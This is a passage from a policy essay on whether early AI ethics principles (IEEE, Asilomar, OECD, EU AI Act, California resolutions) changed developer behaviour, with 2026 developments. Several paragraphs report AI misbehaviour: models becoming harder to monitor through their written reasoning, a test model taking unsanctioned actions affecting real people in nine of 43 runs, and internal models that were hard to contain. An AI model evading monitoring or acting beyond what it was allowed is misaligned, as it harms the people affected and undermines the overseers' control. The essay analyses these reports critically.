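The prospects for understanding the systems are mixed. Anthropic's team for studying the insides of models has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how they work, and now puts more effort into research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's equivalent team had made a similar change by December 2025 (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text already form the basis of monitors at Anthropic, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. IEEE's goal of sufficient transparency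 therefore remains unmet, and two of the teams best placed to reach it have turned to more modest goals.

The drafters also did not foresee that language models would, by good luck, begin to write out their reasoning in ordinary words before answering. They had expected to have to extract reasons from systems that did not store them in readable form. For a while, the written reasoning gave supervisors something close to the "why" button in IEEE's transparency standard, though the reasons given might not be the real ones. Lindsey now expects monitoring of this reasoning to catch fewer problems. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model.

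IEEE's advice to test potentially unsafe systems in secure environments remains sound. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that a model deliberately given internet access took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 test runs.

### Rivals and outside checks

Competition now limits how much outsiders can learn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid revealing information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions, but readers can't check much of the reasoning. IEEE's committee partly anticipated this when it expressed doubts about publishing results other than safety research, but it did not consider that the same data might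 be both safety evidence and a trade secret. The Asilomar participants didn't consider this either, and they asked for cooperation on safety standards and a culture of transparency without allowing for a company's interest in staying ahead.

A promise to hold back is more useful if rivals can see whether others are keeping it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on the leading developers to slow down together, and Wheatley quotes Anthropic's view that computing power is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. If the two companies that both skip their safety tests could see how much computing power the other was using, they could agree on a limit and drop it as soon as either broke it. Each would then gain less by cheating. None of the seven cases tied a duty to the amount of computing power a developer used. Hibbard came closest when he suggested that governments could detect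 secret projects by their electricity and processors.

Some clauses are too vague to judge even now, such as the Partnership on AI's promise of "robust" AI and the Asilomar call for "commensurate" care. The White House's judgement that AGI was very unlikely within 20 years is specific enough to check, but almost ten of those years remain.

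## Whether the documents changed what developers did

A document could have affected developers by changing the decisions of engineers who read it, by supplying material for later rules, or by leading companies to act differently. Agreement with a document is weak evidence that it had any of these effects. Suppose ten companies sign a list of principles and ten do not. Two years later, eight of the signatories test every model for dangerous abilities, compared with three of the others. If seven of the signatories and two of the others were already testing before anyone signed, the number testing rose by one in each group, and signing may have changed nothing. Much better evidence would be a burdensome step that a company took after signing, that similar companies did not take, and that its own records show it took because of the principle, but outsiders seldom see such records.

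### An experiment on software developers

The best-known experiment on engineers tested the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which covers all computing work rather than AI specifically. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Each participant imagined joining a company as a lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text.

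All participants then decided what to do in 11 situations, choosing between two actions or answering "unsure". Most came from questions programmers had posted online, and two resembled recent scandals. In one of those two, the developer could write software that cheats a test, as Volkswagen's engineers had done with emissions. In the other, the developer could copy company data to a personal drive to work at home.

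| Who chose the questionable action | Saw the code | Did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals, cheating software | 21 of 49 | 21 of 56 |
| Students, cheating software | 5 of 29 | 7 of 34 |
| Professionals, copying data | 5 of 49 | 6 of 56 |
| Students, copying data | 0 of 29 | 1 of 34 |

The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals. Forty percent of the professionals would have written the cheating software, and the share was slightly higher among those who had seen the code.

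The experiment does not show that codes are useless. With about 50 professionals in each group, it would probably not have detected the effect of a code that changed the decisions of one professional in ten. The comparison group had also read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared a specific code with a general appeal to ethics. Participants also only reported what they would do.

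Knowing about the real Volkswagen scandal seemed to matter more. None of the 19 students who mentioned it would have written the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 would have. Students who follow such news may be more careful anyway, but McNamara and colleagues reasonably suggest teaching developers through well-known cases. Long-run control of AI is harder to teach this way because the precautions are meant to be in place before a disaster provides a case.

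Studies in other fields have had mixed results, with some finding fewer unethical decisions where people had a code. A meta-analysis cited by Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, may explain this. It found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, but that codes did have an effect when organisations built them into their culture and enforced them. Vakkuri and Kemell (2019), in *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice*, had developers use RESOLVEDD, a method from business ethics, and the developers showed more responsibility in their projects even though they had not chosen to use it. Both findings favour procedures such as the risk assessment in BS 8611 over lists such as Asilomar's, provided that somebody makes engineers follow them.

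### What newer studies found

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. Most of the studies relied on interviews, and only two included controlled experiments.

The studies found that before 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work, and those who tested for bias often did so on their own initiative. From 2023, more companies had set procedures and specialised staff, but developers still lacked training and support from their organisations. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, which is part of the industry they were assessing, though they report failures as well as progress.

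Developers gave different reasons for their greater awareness. Europeans often mentioned EU law, especially the data protection regulation, while Americans and Britons mentioned company policies and public debate. Australians mentioned their government's AI Ethics Principles, which are voluntary. This is some evidence that a list of principles can reach engineers, but it is self-reported and concerns their awareness, which may not match what they did.

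Developers now also write rules for AI agents that write code. Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics by Configuration*, compared 40,079 files of instructions for these agents, from 8,893 public software projects, with the Australian principles and found a matching statement in 39.4 percent of the files. Accountability was the most common subject, usually as a requirement that a person approve an action before the agent takes it. In one project, the agent can write new instructions for itself but can't load them until a person approves them, which is a small, practical version of the control on self-improvement that the Asilomar participants wanted.

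The principles can't be credited with all of this, because such instructions may simply be good engineering, as Gao and colleagues point out. One developer blocked a command that discards work because such commands "have caused work loss multiple times", which is reason enough without an ethics document. The files also differ from the guidelines in what they cover. Most of the guidelines Hagendorff examined discuss fairness, but none of the 93 files that Gao and colleagues read closely for fairness dealt with discrimination, and most were about translation and access for disabled users. The researchers also did not test whether the agents followed the instructions.

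### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

By 2019 many AI guidelines had converged on something close to the four principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice. Brent Mittelstadt, a researcher at Oxford, argued that these principles might have little effect on AI because AI development lacks four supports that made them work fairly well in medicine.

**Common aims.** Doctors and patients both want the patient to get better, and doctors have a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. An AI developer's main duty is to the company and its shareholders, whose interests may conflict with those of the people the system affects. Hospitals and drug companies need money too, but Mittelstadt argues that strict regulation stops them from putting it before patients. The premise that developers lack a common aim with the people affected is convincing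 for a bank's loan software. It is less convincing for long-run control of AI, because a company that lost control of a very capable system would be among the victims. Developers share the aim of keeping control, but they lack confidence that their rivals will act on it.

Medicine has had centuries to work out what a good doctor does, and it revised its standards after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left black men with syphilis untreated. AI developers come from many fields and often never see the people their decisions harm. They can therefore agree on a word such as "fairness" and find out only when they have to build something that they disagree about what it means. Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, also calls the principles meaningless for this reason. Defenders reply that every profession begins without settled norms, and that stating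 a principle can help to create them. Doctors once assumed that they knew best, and respect for patients' choices came later. The newer studies of developers give this reply some support.

Hospitals turn principles into practice through ethics committees, detailed policies and precedents. Mittelstadt found no equivalent for AI with a proven record in commercial use. Procedures existed for considering values during design, but they could not guarantee that the product would reflect those values. He named *Ethically Aligned Design* as an exception to the general lack of technical detail, but said it was not yet clear how widely it would be adopted. IEEE has since published its standards, which give engineers methods to follow, but there is still little evidence that companies use them.

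A negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise, and patients can sue, but a member expelled from the ACM or IEEE can go on writing software. Mittelstadt's strongest premise in 2019 was that AI development lacked accountability comparable to medicine's. This is also the premise most affected by later events, since the EU now has a law with heavy fines for companies. Most places still do not require an individual engineer to have a licence. Mittelstadt suggested licensing developers of high-risk systems, but he also wanted ethics to address companies and their business models, since employers limit what an engineer can do.

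He concluded only that principles are not enough by themselves. The comparison with medicine supports this, but it cannot show how much effect principles have, because the two fields differ in many other ways.

### The OECD principles

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which governments adopted on 22 May, was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Its five principles cover shared growth and well-being, respect for human rights and fairness, openness about how systems work, safety and security, and accountability. Nearly everything in them has a parallel in the earlier texts. The Recommendation acknowledges "important work" in other forums but does not name any earlier list.

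The membership of the expert group that did the preparatory work is better evidence. The OECD lists more than 50 members, including IEEE's managing director, Konstantinos Karachalios, people from DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, and Osamu Sudoh, who had chaired the Japanese group that produced the 2017 draft guidelines. Ali Hessami, who chaired the working group for IEEE 7000, contributed to a subgroup. People who had worked on several of the early documents therefore had a direct chance to pass on their ideas.

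The expert group working on the OECD principles held its last meeting in February 2019. An OECD committee approved the text in mid-March, the same month IEEE published the first edition of *Ethically Aligned Design*. If IEEE influenced the principles, as it says it did, it must have done so mainly through its drafts and its people. The OECD's catalogue of tools now includes the IEEE document, but that shows only that the OECD later considered it useful.

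The influence of the OECD principles is much easier to trace. In June 2019, G20 leaders meeting in Osaka welcomed AI principles that the OECD says were drawn from its Recommendation.

The OECD included little about long-run control in its 2019 text. The text covers risk management, tracing a system's decisions and a "capacity for human determination", but it has no clause on superintelligence, self-improvement or systems that resist correction. When the OECD revised the text in 2024, it added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that behaves in undesired ways. IEEE's committee had asked for something similar in 2016, but by 2024 ChatGPT had led heads of government to discuss the control of AI, which gave the OECD a more recent reason for the addition.

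### California's two resolutions

California clearly borrowed from Asilomar, because the California Legislature's *ACR 215* (2018) named the 23 Asilomar principles and expressed support for them as "guiding values" for AI and for public policy on it. The Assembly passed the resolution in June 2018 and the Senate in August, and the Secretary of State filed it on 7 September. The Senate vote was unanimous, according to the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018).

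A concurrent resolution of this kind states the legislature's opinion and imposes no duty on anyone, which may be why it passed easily. The four California Legislature sessions on record for the resolution lasted about an hour in total, including both floor votes.

In 2023 California legislators tried to repeat the endorsement. The California Legislature's *ACR 96* (2023) passed the Assembly by 74 votes to none on 14 August. The Senate referred it to its judiciary committee on 23 August, the last action on record. A California State Assembly analysis had called the new resolution "virtually identical" to the old one, so its failure to advance made no practical difference. Also on 23 August, the state filed the California Legislature's *SCR 17* (2023), which committed legislators to examining and implementing a newer set of principles, those in the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of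 Rights.

Neither Asilomar resolution required companies to change their behaviour. California later passed a binding AI safety law, but in 2026, eight years after endorsing principles on safety and human control, the state was still working out what to require. That year, OpenAI asked it to add requirements for shutdown controls and independent audits.

### The EU AI Act and its missing standards

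The early principles reached the EU's AI Act indirectly. In 2018 the philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues compared six sets of principles, including the Asilomar list, IEEE's second draft and the tenets of the Partnership on AI. They reduced these to the four principles of medical ethics plus one on explaining AI and holding people accountable for it. Mittelstadt notes that the European Commission's expert group endorsed this finding in its 2019 ethics guidelines. In the Act's preamble, the EU cites the seven requirements in those guidelines and encourages developers to take them into account.

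The early texts did have influence this way, but most of what was distinctive about them did not carry over. Floridi and colleagues were looking for common ground, so their framework has no separate principle on superintelligence or self-improvement. The preamble is also not binding by itself.

The binding articles require high-risk systems to have, for example, an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and leave the details to harmonised technical standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. These standards are voluntary but have much of the force of law, because a company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities assume its system meets the requirements the standard covers. A company may comply in some other way, but then it has to show that its system meets the requirements.

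A company that follows IEEE 7001 on transparency does not get this presumption, because IEEE is not one of the European bodies. The bodies responsible, CEN and CENELEC, missed their first deadline of April 2025. That November the Commission proposed delaying the main duties for high-risk systems by up to 16 months from August 2026, largely because the standards were not ready. At the start of 2026, developers still lacked the standards that were supposed to tell engineers how to comply with the law.

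### Did the companies stop racing?

Race avoidance is a good test of whether the documents influenced companies, because it requires them to make large sacrifices. Under Asilomar principle 5, developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety standards. The Future of Life Institute reported that research leaders at DeepMind, Google Brain, OpenAI, Facebook and Apple had endorsed the Asilomar principles by 2018. Signatories included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Jeff Dean of Google.

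In March 2023 the institute itself concluded that the companies were not following the principles. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, quoted principle 20 on "commensurate care", and said that such planning was not happening and that laboratories were in an "out-of-control race". The letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading laboratory announced such a pause. In May Google told developers that its next model, Gemini, was still in training, and in December it presented the largest version as better than GPT-4 on most tests. Musk, who had signed the principles, also signed the letter, and he launched a new AI company, xAI, in July 2023.

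Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. This was consistent with the letter, but it does not show that the letter influenced OpenAI. Altman was correcting a claim in an early version of the letter that the training was already under way, and he did not say that the letter had changed the company's plans.

A company can refuse to pause without breaking principle 5, since it could work fast and still test thoroughly. There has also been some of the cooperation the principle recommends. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for dangerous tendencies and published the results. Each risked having a rival find embarrassing faults, though this was a small sacrifice compared with delaying a product. Both companies also had more immediate reasons to do it than the 2017 principle, including the wish to show governments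 that they could cooperate.

The Future of Life Institute has since gone beyond asking for restraint, and its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a conditional ban. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed it, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not, which exposed a disagreement that the Asilomar wording had hidden.

### The Safety Index

The institute also publishes an AI Safety Index, and seven outside experts graded nine companies for its Summer 2026 edition. Anthropic ranked first overall and in five of the six areas, according to *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026). But *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (AFP, 2026) reports that the industry as a whole was failing to deal with "existential" threats. Krishan adds that companies had reversed earlier bans on military use and abandoned red lines, and that the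 panel criticised even Anthropic for "questionable military engagements".

The institute campaigns for binding rules, so it has an interest in showing that voluntary ones have failed, although it does not set the grades itself. The index is more useful for comparing companies than for explaining their behavior. Anthropic did not exist in 2017, so its first place cannot result from a promise it made at Asilomar, though its founders may have brought ideas from there. The abandoned red lines are more informative because they show that a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment when keeping it becomes a burden.

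### Who could delay a release?

In 2026 there was finally a clear case of a leading model being delayed, at the request of the US government. OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the government wanted time to assess what the model could do, and released it to the public on 9 July. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) compares this with an earlier directive asking Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over their hacking abilities. The request, the delay and the reason are all on record for GPT-5.6, but that kind of evidence is missing for the principles.

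Some people in the industry have tried to limit AI regulation. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes a political fund that started with more than $100 million for this purpose, from backers including OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. By October 2026 its donations had dried up, and funds that favour AI safety had become a major force in the midterm elections. OpenAI itself was asking California for stricter rules, so even one company's leaders did not act together.

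In November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and the unreleased models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

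Anthropic's last point matters for judging any restraint, because a company that withholds a model from customers but uses it to build the next one is still racing. The Japanese guidelines of 2017 would not have covered this, since they exempted work in closed laboratories. There would be stronger evidence that a company was avoiding a race if it stopped training a model while a rival continued, or gave the rival a safety method it could have kept to itself. Crediting the early documents would also require a record of the decision that mentioned them, or testimony from people who had opposed the step until a principle changed their minds. The tests Axios described would be reason enough for staff to worry even if nobody at either company had read the Asilomar list.

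Dario Amodei's career illustrates the difficulty. He spoke at the Asilomar conference, and his call in September 2026 for the leading developers to slow down together fits principle 5 well. But at least some of the influence ran from him to the documents, because he had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* half a year before the conference, and IEEE's committee had already built much of its chapter on the paper.
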